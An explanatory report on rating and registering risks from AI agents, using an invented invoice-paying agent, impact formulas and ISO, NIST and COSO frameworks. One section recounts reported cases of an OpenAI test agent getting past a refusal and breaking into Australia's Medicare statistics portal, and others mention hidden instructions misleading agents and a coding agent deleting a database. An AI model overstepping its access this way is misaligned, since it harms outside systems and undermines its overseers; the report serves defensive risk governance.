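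Counting doesn't help with the rare incident, which the assessors put at 5% a year, because several years without one would be normal whether the true rate was 5% or 15%. Counting also doesn't help with split payments unless someone looks for them. For these risks, the company has to rely on tests and on controls that work however often the agent tries.

Automating the whole assessment with language models would reduce the cost further, but the ratings might then change even when the agent had not. Naik and colleagues used language models to grade 30 public agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when they saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 did. A company that reassessed its agents this way every night would receive many false alarms, and its staff might soon ignore them.

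A safeguard that takes less work is to record what each likelihood rating depends on. For the model update, the risk register entry could read "3, based on 500 invoices, model version of 12 March, four tools, €10,000 limit, no memory between sessions". When any of these items changes, the person who approves the change can see that the test no longer supports the rating of 3. Until someone repeats the test, the company can keep the old model version or have a clerk release the payments.

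## What impact scales leave out

Impact ratings depend on assumptions too, mainly about how quickly harm builds up and how much of it the company can undo. Most scales record neither. The invoice company's scale has bands for money only, but many organisations add columns for other kinds of harm, as in this invented example:

| Level | Money lost | Operations | Law | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
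| 1 | Under €10,000 | One team loses a few hours | Nothing to report | Nobody outside notices |
| 2 | €10,000 to €100,000 | One department stops for a day | A regulator asks questions | A few suppliers complain |
| 3 | €100,000 to €1 million | A main service stops for a day | A fine or a lawsuit | The trade press reports it |
| 4 | €1 million to €10 million | A main service stops for a week | A heavy fine | Large customers leave |
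| 5 | Over €10 million | The company stops for a month | Loss of a licence | Lasting loss of trust |

Assessors take an asset and ask what would happen if it lost confidentiality (outsiders read it), integrity (someone changes it without authority) or availability (staff can't use it). They rate each loss in every column and usually keep the highest rating. For the supplier database, a leak of bank details might rate 3 for law, a day without the database 2 for operations, and false account numbers 4 for money, so the database would get a 4.

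The impact scale includes duration in its operations column but not in its money column. Assessors ask how long an outage would last, but they tend to treat a false account number as a single loss. That works for a clerk, because a colleague will ask about the account after the clerk has paid only a few invoices into it. The agent keeps paying 50 invoices an hour, and because the payments succeed, they trigger no alert.

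### Speed, detection and reversal

A simple estimate puts time back into the rating:

Impact = harmful actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent × value per action × share that nobody can reverse

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent pay every invoice into the wrong account, and someone stops it after two hours. Regular suppliers receive 40% of the payments and return the money, but the other 60% go to strangers who don't. The impact is 50 payments an hour × 2 hours × €3,000 × 0.6 = €180,000, a rating of 3. If the same fault continues for 16 hours, or two working days, the impact is €1.44 million, a rating of 4. The earlier loss estimates used these two amounts for the rare incident.

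At these figures the company loses €90,000 for each hour the agent runs, so every band of the money scale corresponds to a length of time. The table compares the agent with a clerk who makes the same mistake at five invoices an hour:

| Impact rating | Agent stopped after | Clerk stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 7 minutes | Less than 67 minutes |
| 2 | 7 to 67 minutes | 67 minutes to 11 hours |
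| 3 | 67 minutes to 11 hours | 11 to 111 hours |
| 4 | 11 to 111 hours | 111 to 1,111 hours |
| 5 | More than 111 hours | More than 1,111 hours |

The agent is ten times as fast as the clerk, and each band is ten times as wide as the one below, so the agent rates one level higher for the same delay. To keep the rating at 1, someone would have to stop the agent before it next checked its mailbox. No clerk can watch it that closely, but software can. The payment system could, for example, block the agent's account after three payments in a row to accounts the company has never paid before.

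The hours in the formula cover both detecting the fault and stopping the agent. If the accounts department notices the fault after one hour but needs another to find someone who can disable the agent's account, the agent runs for two hours. Companies can use a drill to measure how long stopping the agent takes.

The irreversible share usually rises with the delay, because recipients have more time to move the money. If it rose from 0.6 after two hours to 0.8 after 16, the longer incident would cost €1.92 million, nearly eleven times as much as the shorter one. The company can also design the payment system to reduce this share. If the system held every payment for one working day before sending it, staff could cancel everything from the previous eight hours. The two-hour incident would then cost nothing, and the 16-hour one would cost €720,000. But suppliers would get their money a day later,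 an example of how a treatment can create new risks, as ISO notes in its definition of risk treatment.

Detection time and reversibility belong in the impact rating rather than the likelihood rating, because neither affects how often a fault starts. The register entry should state the assumed value of each, for example "3, assuming two hours to stop and 60% lost". Otherwise, if the company later cancels the evening shift in accounts and faults take longer to stop, nobody will notice that the rating of 3 no longer holds.

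A payment that is later reversed can still leave a company short of cash until the money comes back. In the 16-hour case, €2.4 million leaves the company's account, and the €960,000 that comes back may arrive after payday. A company with little cash should rate the full €2.4 million as well as the final loss.

### Where the formula fails

In the formula, harm grows in proportion to the number of actions, but some harms don't grow this way. An agent that sends the whole supplier list to a stranger does all the damage in one message, and stopping it a minute later doesn't reduce the harm. The coding agent at PocketOS wiped a production database with one call. Faster detection doesn't help in such cases, but limiting the agent's access does. Assessors should therefore ask how much harm the worst single action would do and whether the agent can take it.

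Some harms level off. An agent that pays invoices twice runs out of unpaid invoices, and one that empties an account can't take more than the balance. Harm can also jump at a threshold, as when a supplier unpaid for 30 days stops delivering parts, halting production at a factory.

The average value per action is a poor guide to impact when an attacker chooses the actions. The thief in the first assessment made payments of €9,500 to stay under the €10,000 approval limit, and made them faster than the agent could. To estimate the impact of an attack, assessors should use the payment system's enforced limits instead of the agent's usual pace and average payment.

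Because the formula multiplies its inputs, their uncertainties compound. If the delay could be anywhere from one to 40 hours and the irreversible share from 0.3 to 0.9, the invoice agent's impact ranges from €45,000 to €5.4 million, or from a rating of 2 to 4. The delay accounts for a factor of 40 and the share for a factor of three, so the company should investigate the delay first. The formula also covers only one agent, but several agents with the same fault could fail together.

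### Harm to outsiders

When the invoice agent pays €12,000 into the wrong account, the supplier has to wait for its money. A large supplier will hardly notice the delay, but a joinery with two employees may be unable to pay their wages. The company rates both cases 2 on its impact scale because it owes the same amount either way.

This follows from ISO's definition of impact, which counts only effects on the organisation's own objectives. Harm to the joinery counts if it leads to a lawsuit, breaks a law the company means to obey, or conflicts with a stated aim such as paying small suppliers on time. A company without such an aim could rate the same harm lower.

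An agent can also harm people who have no dealings with its operator. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, on a question about public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and messages, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

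The agent did little damage. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, rated the impact "low", consistent with a scale based on data sensitivity.

The response took much longer than the breach. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to checking the facts. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness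 and took the portal offline on 15 September, so anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it for 88 days after the breach.

If the invoice company also took from early Thursday to Tuesday evening to act on a warning, its agent would work another 32 hours after someone reported the fault. At €90,000 an hour, that would cost €2.88 million.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing in October that Services Australia might never have noticed the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". In such a case, the detection time depends on whether the agent's operator reviews its records and decides to tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that this decision is currently theirs, The Standard reported in *Australia to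 mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its training models in real time during tests. He said this allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### What the Australian review has found

The Australian government ordered a rapid review on 24 September. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) covered whether existing laws, reporting rules and information-sharing arrangements were fit for an incident involving AI. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) also quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promising an investigation into why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

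The public doesn't yet have a full answer to either question. On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies. One recommendation is a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The deputy prime minister said the report showed that Australia had very good cyber protections. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agency learning of the breach from an email, and outsiders can't check it without the report.

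Albanese described the reporting of such incidents as mandatory, but the recommendations only call for officials to consider a reporting rule, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government doesn't plan to introduce its AI legislation until 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and that the information the agent took has since become public.

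Albanese called the direct implications "minor", in line with the agency's rating, and announced a regulator at the same press conference. An assessor at OpenAI who considered only the data a research agent might reach would have rated the impact 1 or 2. In the legal and reputational categories, a new regulator and a parliamentary hearing look more like a 4. Nobody could have predicted those consequences from the content of the files. The breach alarmed the government because an agent had got past a refusal and OpenAI took so long to report it.

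### Interested parties and ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 27005 is broader than its definition of impact suggests. A note under that definition states that any consequence "can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects", and another allows for indirect effects. Clause 6.2 covers the basic requirements of interested parties, and the external context includes their needs and expectations. An assessor at the invoice company could therefore list prompt payment as a requirement of small suppliers, trace the late payment's effect on the joinery's wages, and use the existing text to justify a higher rating.

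Listing interested parties works for suppliers, whom the company knows. It works less well for outsiders like Services Australia, which OpenAI had no reason to list until the agent tried its portal. A company knows in advance which systems conventional software will contact, but an agent with internet access chooses them as it works. The assessors would therefore have to consider kinds of outsiders, such as "the owner of any website the agent can reach".

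Interested parties also have limited influence over the decision. ISO describes consultation as an input to decisions, not as joint decision making. The head of finance can accept a risk that falls mostly on suppliers after consulting them, or without their knowledge if nobody thought to include them.

ISO/IEC 42005, a separate standard that ISO published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society throughout a system's life. In *The Silent Standard*, the blogger cbuctok recommends it to organisations that already follow ISO/IEC 27001, but points out that it doesn't provide technical controls for the threats that agents face. It therefore complements a security assessment but can't replace one.

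Starting from assets produces a different list of consequences than starting from the people affected. For the invoice agent, an ISO/IEC 27005 assessor starts with the supplier database and asks what its corruption would cost the company. Someone starting from the people affected would list a late payment that affects the joinery's employees, a demand that a stranger repay €3,000 they received by mistake and have already spent, and a leak of private data about a sole trader whose business account is also a private one. They would list these harms even if none of them ever cost the company anything.

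Some security managers will object that a risk register exists to protect the organisation, and that adding other people's losses makes its ratings hard to compare. Some harm may also be counted twice, since a fine for harming suppliers partly reflects that harm. The company can manage both problems by giving outsiders' losses their own column and using the highest rating instead of adding the columns together. It still has to decide how much a supplier's hardship should count when the company itself loses nothing, a question it can't answer from either standard.

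### When nobody can tell which agent acted

Suppose the invoice agent shares a payment account with three clerks and a second agent that handles travel expenses. After the 16-hour incident, the bank's record shows only that the payments came from that account, so the company can't tell which payments the faulty agent made.

Checking payments after an incident can cost more if the records don't identify the agent that made them. If they do identify it, a clerk has to check the 800 payments it made during the incident, which costs about €5,300 at ten minutes each and €40 an hour. If they don't, and nobody knows when the fault began, the clerk may have to check every payment since the last audit. Three months of invoices alone would be 25,000 payments and cost about €167,000 to check. That is nearly as much as the company lost in the two-hour incident, and the company would have to pay it even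 if every payment turned out to be correct.

The company may also have to stop both agents because it doesn't know which one is at fault, delaying invoices and expenses. The hours in the impact formula continue to add up until the company stops the faulty one.

It can also be hard to establish who authorized an agent's action. If an agent pays a disputed invoice, a manager may have approved the payment, the agent may have treated an automatic reply as approval, or an instruction hidden in the invoice may have caused it. The company would blame a different party in each case, but a log entry that reads "agent paid invoice" would not distinguish between these cases. The supplier could argue that the company accepted the invoice by paying it, and an insurer could question a claim if the cause of the loss is unclear. The software should therefore record which agent acted, what triggered the action,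 which instruction the agent followed and who, if anyone, approved it.

Few published figures show what such investigations cost. Information Age reported in October that OpenAI had publicly said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing possible misbehaviour by its agents. Its models were searching about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 specialised processors, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. That figure is for one of the largest AI developers searching records that exist, so it gives no estimate for a company whose records are missing. OpenAI had the evidence of the Medicare breach from June but found it only in August, which suggests that keeping every record isn't enough if nobody can search them quickly.

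Services Australia had less information than OpenAI. More than a week after the email, its staff were still reading their own logs to confirm that the agent had done no more than OpenAI's notification stated, according to Information Age.

### An adapted scale

The scale below is an untested illustration. It keeps the company's money bands, so that agent risks remain comparable with others in the register, but replaces the gross amount with the result of the impact formula. Speed, detection time and reversibility have no separate columns because the formula already includes them. Where harm doesn't grow with the number of actions, the assessors enter the cost of the worst single action.

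| Level | Money lost for good | People outside the company | Records of what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under €10,000 | Nobody suffers more than a brief inconvenience | They show the agent, the trigger and the authority for each action |
| 2 | €10,000 to €100,000 | A few people wait for money or lose time, and the company makes it good | They have gaps that staff can fill within a day |
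| 3 | €100,000 to €1 million | Someone suffers hardship, or private data leaks | They show which agent acted but not on whose authority |
| 4 | €1 million to €10 million | Many people suffer losses that the company can't fully repair | They don't separate the agent's actions from other people's or programs' |
| 5 | Over €10 million | Someone suffers severe and lasting harm | They are missing or altered, and nobody can establish what happened |

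A company whose scale already has columns for operations, law and reputation would keep them alongside these. Assessors rate each column, use the highest rating and record which column it came from, since a 4 for records needs different treatment from a 4 for money.

Taking the highest rating can exaggerate an agent's impact. An agent with poor records that only sorts incoming mail would get a 4, even though it can hardly hurt anyone. The company could avoid this by using the last column only for agents that can pay, delete, publish or change records.

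The new scale gives the rare incident the same ratings as the old one, 3 if someone stops the agent after two hours and 4 after 16. The misprinted account number had a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2 on the old scale, so the company could accept it at a level of 8. If the supplier that waits a month for €12,000 is the joinery, the second column raises the impact to 3 and the level to 12, and the company would have to treat the risk. One control it already knows, holding payments to a changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier, costs about €1,300 a year.

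## How agent risks enter the enterprise register

The finance department has rated the invoice agent's risks, but the board works from the enterprise register. When other people compile that register, they rescale the department's entries, merge them with others or leave them out, and this can remove the facts that matter most for agents.

### From one register to the next

The enterprise risk frameworks of COSO, ISO and the US budget office follow much the same steps as an ISO/IEC 27005 assessment. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) note how similar the three frameworks are in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, part of the IR 8286 series from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

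COSO, a joint initiative of five professional bodies, asks managers in its 2017 framework to consider risk both when they choose a strategy and when they carry it out. It also wants leaders to take a portfolio view, which means looking at the organisation's risks together rather than one at a time.

*Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine a company's separate risk spreadsheets in three phases. Neither COSO's framework nor ISO 31000 explains how to do this.

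In the first phase, aggregation, each business unit collects the registers of its systems and departments, and the enterprise then collects the units' registers. Every risk keeps an identifier that traces it to its source, so risk 1 from system A becomes A-1.

In the second phase, normalisation, staff convert the entries to one format. They rename columns, fill gaps with default values, translate one scale into another and drop columns that the next level doesn't need. Common criteria can also cover time, including how fast a risk turns into a loss. For example, a company could record that a fault in the invoice agent costs €90,000 an hour.

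In the third phase, analysis, risk managers merge similar risks, remove those too rare or too small for the next level, and look into cases where two departments treated the same risk differently. The most important security risks then go into the enterprise risk register, from which leaders select the top risks for a short list called the enterprise risk profile.

Suppose the company's enterprise scale has wider bands than the finance department's, because it also has to cover the loss of a factory:

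| Enterprise impact | Money lost | Finance department's impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under €1 million | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | €1 million to €10 million | 4 |
| 3 | €10 million to €100 million | 5 |
| 4 | €100 million to €1 billion | 5 |
| 5 | Over €1 billion | 5 |

After treatment, all four risks in the first assessment of the invoice agent had an impact of 3, so each becomes a 1. A risk manager would probably leave them out of the enterprise register. That is sensible for a single agent, because a €120,000 error is too small to need the board's attention.

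### Fifty agents on one model

Suppose the company runs fifty agents in different departments. Each has a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs €180,000, the same as the invoice agent's two-hour incident. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.02 = 1 a year, whatever causes them.

If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The chance that all fifty agents fail is 0.02^50, which is effectively zero. If all the failures have one shared cause, the company has a 98% chance of a year without any failure and a 2% chance that all fifty agents fail. In an intermediate case, each agent might have a 1% chance of failing by itself and a 1% chance of failing together with all the others.

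| | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | About 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 64% | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | Effectively zero | 1% | 2% |
| Expected yearly loss | €180,000 | About €180,000 | €180,000 |
| Chance of losing over €1 million | 0.05% | 1% | 2% |

In the earlier loss estimates, the company tolerated a 1% yearly chance of losing more than €1 million. If agents fail independently, the chance is far below that limit, because six would have to fail in the same year to lose that much. The company would exceed its tolerance if all the failures shared one cause, with a loss of €9 million, although the average loss would be the same.

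Running many agents on one model moves the company closer to the right-hand column. An invoice layout or hidden instruction that misleads one agent may well mislead the others, and a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day. The agents still differ in their instructions, tools and limits, so a model that starts to misread dates might cause errors in the agents that handle invoices and contracts but not in the one that sorts mail. A few years of incident records won't show how much of the risk the agents share. The company can get some idea by running the same awkward documents through several agents and counting how often they fail together.

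Listing the fifty risks on separate register lines hides the problem. Each has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3, which gives a level of 3, and the company accepts anything up to 9. At the enterprise level, each has an impact of 1, so a risk manager who removes minor risks would have a good reason to remove each one and would end up removing all fifty.

Merging the entries can also understate the risk. For similar risks, Quinn and colleagues suggest, as one option, a three-point estimate. The manager takes the lowest value in the registers as the best case, the highest as the worst, and the mean of the others as the most likely. With fifty identical entries, all three values are the same, so the merged entry reads "2% a year, €180,000". That implies an expected loss of €3,600 a year, a fiftieth of the real figure, because the method treats the entries as opinions about one risk when the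 company has fifty separate chances to lose money. The NIST report warns that formulas don't replace judgement, and it mentions shared risks that may need a central response. But a manager can recognise a shared risk only if the entries include the model each agent runs on, and staff drop that kind of technical detail when they pass entries up to the enterprise register.

Even a correct combined line looks harmless as a rating. A 2% chance of losing €9 million scores 1 for likelihood and 4 for impact on the finance department's scales, so its level is 4 and the company would accept it. The conflict with the company's tolerance is visible only when someone records the probability and the amount. For boards that want risk in financial terms, Quinn and colleagues mention reporting the probable maximum loss, which here would draw attention to the €9 million.

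### Dependence on the supplier

Other companies also share the cause. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers of foundation models account for over 80% of deployments. A defect at one of them might affect the invoice company's bank, software suppliers and outside accountants at the same time.

If the company ran 25 agents on each of two unrelated models from different providers, a shared fault would usually cost €4.5 million instead of €9 million. But either model could fail, so the chance of losing more than €1 million would rise from 2% to about 4%. The split therefore increases the risk as measured against the company's tolerance. It would be worthwhile if the company could survive a loss of €4.5 million but not one of €9 million.

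Staggered updates are cheaper. The company gives a new model version to five agents first and waits a week before updating the rest, so a fault that appears in that week costs at most 5 × €180,000 = €900,000. This works only if the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version. It does not protect against a hidden instruction that already works on the current version or a change the supplier makes without announcing it.

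A supplier can also withdraw a model for legal, commercial or safety reasons, which would stop all fifty agents on the same morning. If only the invoice agent stopped for ten working days, 4,000 invoices worth €12 million would build up unless the company found ten clerks to process them, at about 40 a day each. Once the model returned, the agent could clear the backlog in another ten days by working 16 hours a day, and with payment terms of 30 days, few suppliers would notice. With all fifty agents stopped, however, each department's emergency plan may be to borrow staff from another department. Nobody has a reason to compare these plans when each agent has its own line in the register.

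### One register or two

One argument against a separate process for agents, given under the first view, is that it splits a single scenario between departments. Another is that a company that keeps agents in one register and ordinary software in another can't add up losses that involve both. The United States' draft cybersecurity profile for AI also builds on an existing framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's summary, says the profile adds a layer of AI priorities to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework without replacing any other framework.

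The best argument for a separate process is that much of the harm from AI has nothing to do with security. An agent that screens job applications could reject older applicants for years without any breach, and a team looking for lost confidentiality, integrity or availability would probably not notice. NIST is considering a similar division in its incident guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible update with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The NIST report behind the plan warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

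The case for separation is about who looks for risks, while the case for a single register is about where the findings are recorded. A company can therefore let AI specialists assess the screening agent and still enter their findings in the common register, using the same scales and one line per scenario, whoever found it. If a customer or regulator insists on a separate AI register, the company can produce one by filtering the common register for entries that involve a model.

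### What the AI standards add

A company with an ISMS will soon hear that it also needs an AI standard. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, summarise the main candidates, and much of their content is familiar from information security:

| Document | What it adds | What an ISMS already provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI that an auditor can certify | Policy, roles, objectives and continual improvement |
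| ISO/IEC 23894 | Techniques for finding, analysing and treating risks specific to AI | The risk process, since ISO/IEC 27005 also follows ISO 31000 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage | Oversight, context and treatment |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Risks such as invented facts and harmful content, with measures such as testing before deployment | Privacy and cybersecurity risks |

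Irigoyen and colleagues list both ISO standards as "certifiable", but ISO/IEC 23894, like ISO/IEC 27005, is guidance, and a company can't get a certificate for it. They describe the NIST framework as assessing likelihood and impact, with numbers where possible. The framework therefore doesn't resolve the dispute over ratings, and a company that adopts it still has to choose a scale.

ISO/IEC 42001 adds most for companies whose AI systems make decisions about people, because it requires them to assess the effects on individuals and society. It adds less for the invoice agent, where its most useful contribution is a life cycle for agents that Help Net Security draws from it. The company registers each agent when it starts, lets temporary ones expire automatically, and requires regular justification for the access of long-lived ones. A security team can add this to an existing ISMS. A second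 certificate makes more sense when customers ask for one, and the company can then run both systems with one set of audits and management reviews.

### NIST's work on agents in late 2026

None of these four documents was written for agents, and the detailed US guidance that would cover them is mostly unfinished. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

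NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols for agents, and fund research on security and on how agents prove their identity (NIST, 2026). It began with a request for information on agent security, a paper on agent identity, and a plan to hold listening sessions from April.

Work on agent identity has gone furthest. In August, NIST wrote that identity management has faced many of the problems with agents' identities for decades. On 27 October it published ten design principles, after its earlier paper had drawn more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the main ones. Each agent should have its own identity, which the company can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable,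 and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is at an earlier stage. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. It planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

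SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is general, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single agents and groups of agents among five proposed uses. In a January outline, NIST (2026) put the agent overlay last in its order of release, so companies that want a list of controls for agents will wait longest. NIST meant to issue the first two drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. The project page, last updated on 20 October, offers only the outline for predictive AI, so the schedule has probably slipped.

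NIST has finished one document on agents that exceed their instructions, a set of ten voluntary practices published in October with the National Security Agency and CISA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* groups them under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices are mainly for developers who train and test advanced models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, objects that the document leaves out actions caused by prompt injection because it treats them as instructed. On that reading, the document would not cover the hidden-instruction attack on the invoice agent.

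The invoice company therefore has to write its register entries without waiting for American guidance. It can already use the IR 8286 series for the register itself and the identity principles for the fields on ownership and access.

### Who owns the risk

At the invoice company, the IT department sets up the agent, the finance department uses it, and an outside supplier changes the model. Each can cause a loss without consulting the others. The assessors made the head of finance the risk owner, which fits ISO's definition only if that person has the authority to manage the risk.

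Quinn and colleagues suggest that in a commercial enterprise the risk owner may be the business owner, such as the general manager of a unit. IT also has a reasonable claim to own the risk, because its staff understand the agent and can switch it off. But IT can't decide whether faster payments are worth an occasional error, and the money comes out of another department's budget. Quinn and colleagues also expect the owner to know the state of the risk at all times. A head of finance can't do this if IT gives the agent a new tool and doesn't mention it until the next quarterly meeting.

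The company can deal with this by leaving the risk with one owner and giving the others duties. IT has to inform the head of finance, with test results, before it changes the agent's instructions, tools or access. The supplier's contract has to require the supplier to give notice of new model versions. The head of finance also needs a way to stop the agent without asking IT, because the owner's authority would otherwise have no practical effect.

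The supplier can't own the company's risk, even if a contract obliges it to pay compensation. It can't accept the residual risk on the company's behalf, and the company will still owe its own suppliers if the agent pays someone else. NIST's principle of tracing each agent to whoever launched it doesn't settle ownership either, because an agent that runs on a timer may trace back to an engineer who set the timer two years ago and has since left. Quinn and colleagues advise recording both a role and a named person, and checking the assignment periodically, such as monthly. They also suggest comparing the owner's skills with what the risk demands and, if they fall short, training the person, hiring someone or choosing a different response.

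A shared failure also needs an owner. Even a careful department head can't delay a model update for the other 49 agents, so the combined line in the enterprise register belongs to someone with authority over all 50 agents, such as the chief operating officer.

Many companies don't seem to have reached this point. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In another survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between the two results, but their summary gives no sample size for either survey, and part of the gap may come from the questions, since "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature". Both results are also opinions, and neither shows how many companies could list their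 agents with an owner for each, which would be a better test of governance than asking managers whether theirs is mature.

### The register entry and the risk appetite

The Mitiga co-founder recommends an inventory that gives each agent's owner, access and underlying model. If the company adds those facts to its risk register, the model column lets it find every agent that a shared fault could affect. The table shows the finance department's entry for the model-update risk beside the enterprise line for all fifty agents:

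| Field | Finance register, F-3 | Enterprise register, E-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A new model version pays invoices that don't match the records | A fault in the shared model makes many agents fail together |
| Agents | Invoice agent | All fifty, including F-3 |
| Model | Supplier's version of 12 March | Same supplier, all versions in use |
| Access | Reads mail and supplier records; pays up to €10,000 per invoice | See each agent's entry |
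| Trigger | Timer, every 15 minutes | Varies |
| Likelihood | 3, from tests on 500 past invoices | 2% a year, an estimate |
| Impact | 3, up to €120,000 if accounts compares payments weekly | €9 million if all fifty fail |
| Treatment | Fixed version, tests, weekly comparison | Five agents receive each update a week before the rest |
| After treatment | Level 9, accepted | €900,000, if the fault comes with an update and appears within a week |
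| Owner | Head of finance, by name | Chief operating officer, by name |
| Must report changes | IT, model supplier | All fifty risk owners |

The enterprise line gives a probability and amounts instead of ratings. It has its own identifier and refers to F-3, so someone who doubts the 2% can check it against the departments' entries.

To accept or reject either line, the owners need a statement of risk appetite. Companies often write something like "low appetite for financial loss", which doesn't help an engineer decide whether an agent may change a phone number. A statement for the invoice agent can name the actions:

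> The invoice agent may read invoices, compare them with supplier records, and pay approved invoices of up to €10,000 into accounts on file. It may not change bank or contact details, pay a disputed invoice, or start other agents. Any other action needs the head of finance's written approval before IT gives the agent access. Anyone in accounts may stop the agent, but only the head of finance may restart it. Across all its agents, the company accepts at most a 1% chance a year of losing more than €1 million.

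IT can enforce most of this through access rights. The ban on paying disputed invoices is harder to enforce, because the payment system needs a record of which invoices are in dispute. If managers record disputes only in their own email, the ban is just an instruction to the model. The company should therefore check whether a control enforces each prohibition. If none does, it should build one or record the gap as a risk.

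The last sentence of the statement applies to the enterprise line. A 2% chance of losing €9 million puts the company outside its appetite until it staggers its updates. Quinn and colleagues recommend turning appetite into limits and indicators that managers can watch. Here, a sixth failure would take the loss above €1 million, so the chief operating officer can track how many agents receive a new model version on the same day and limit the first group to five.
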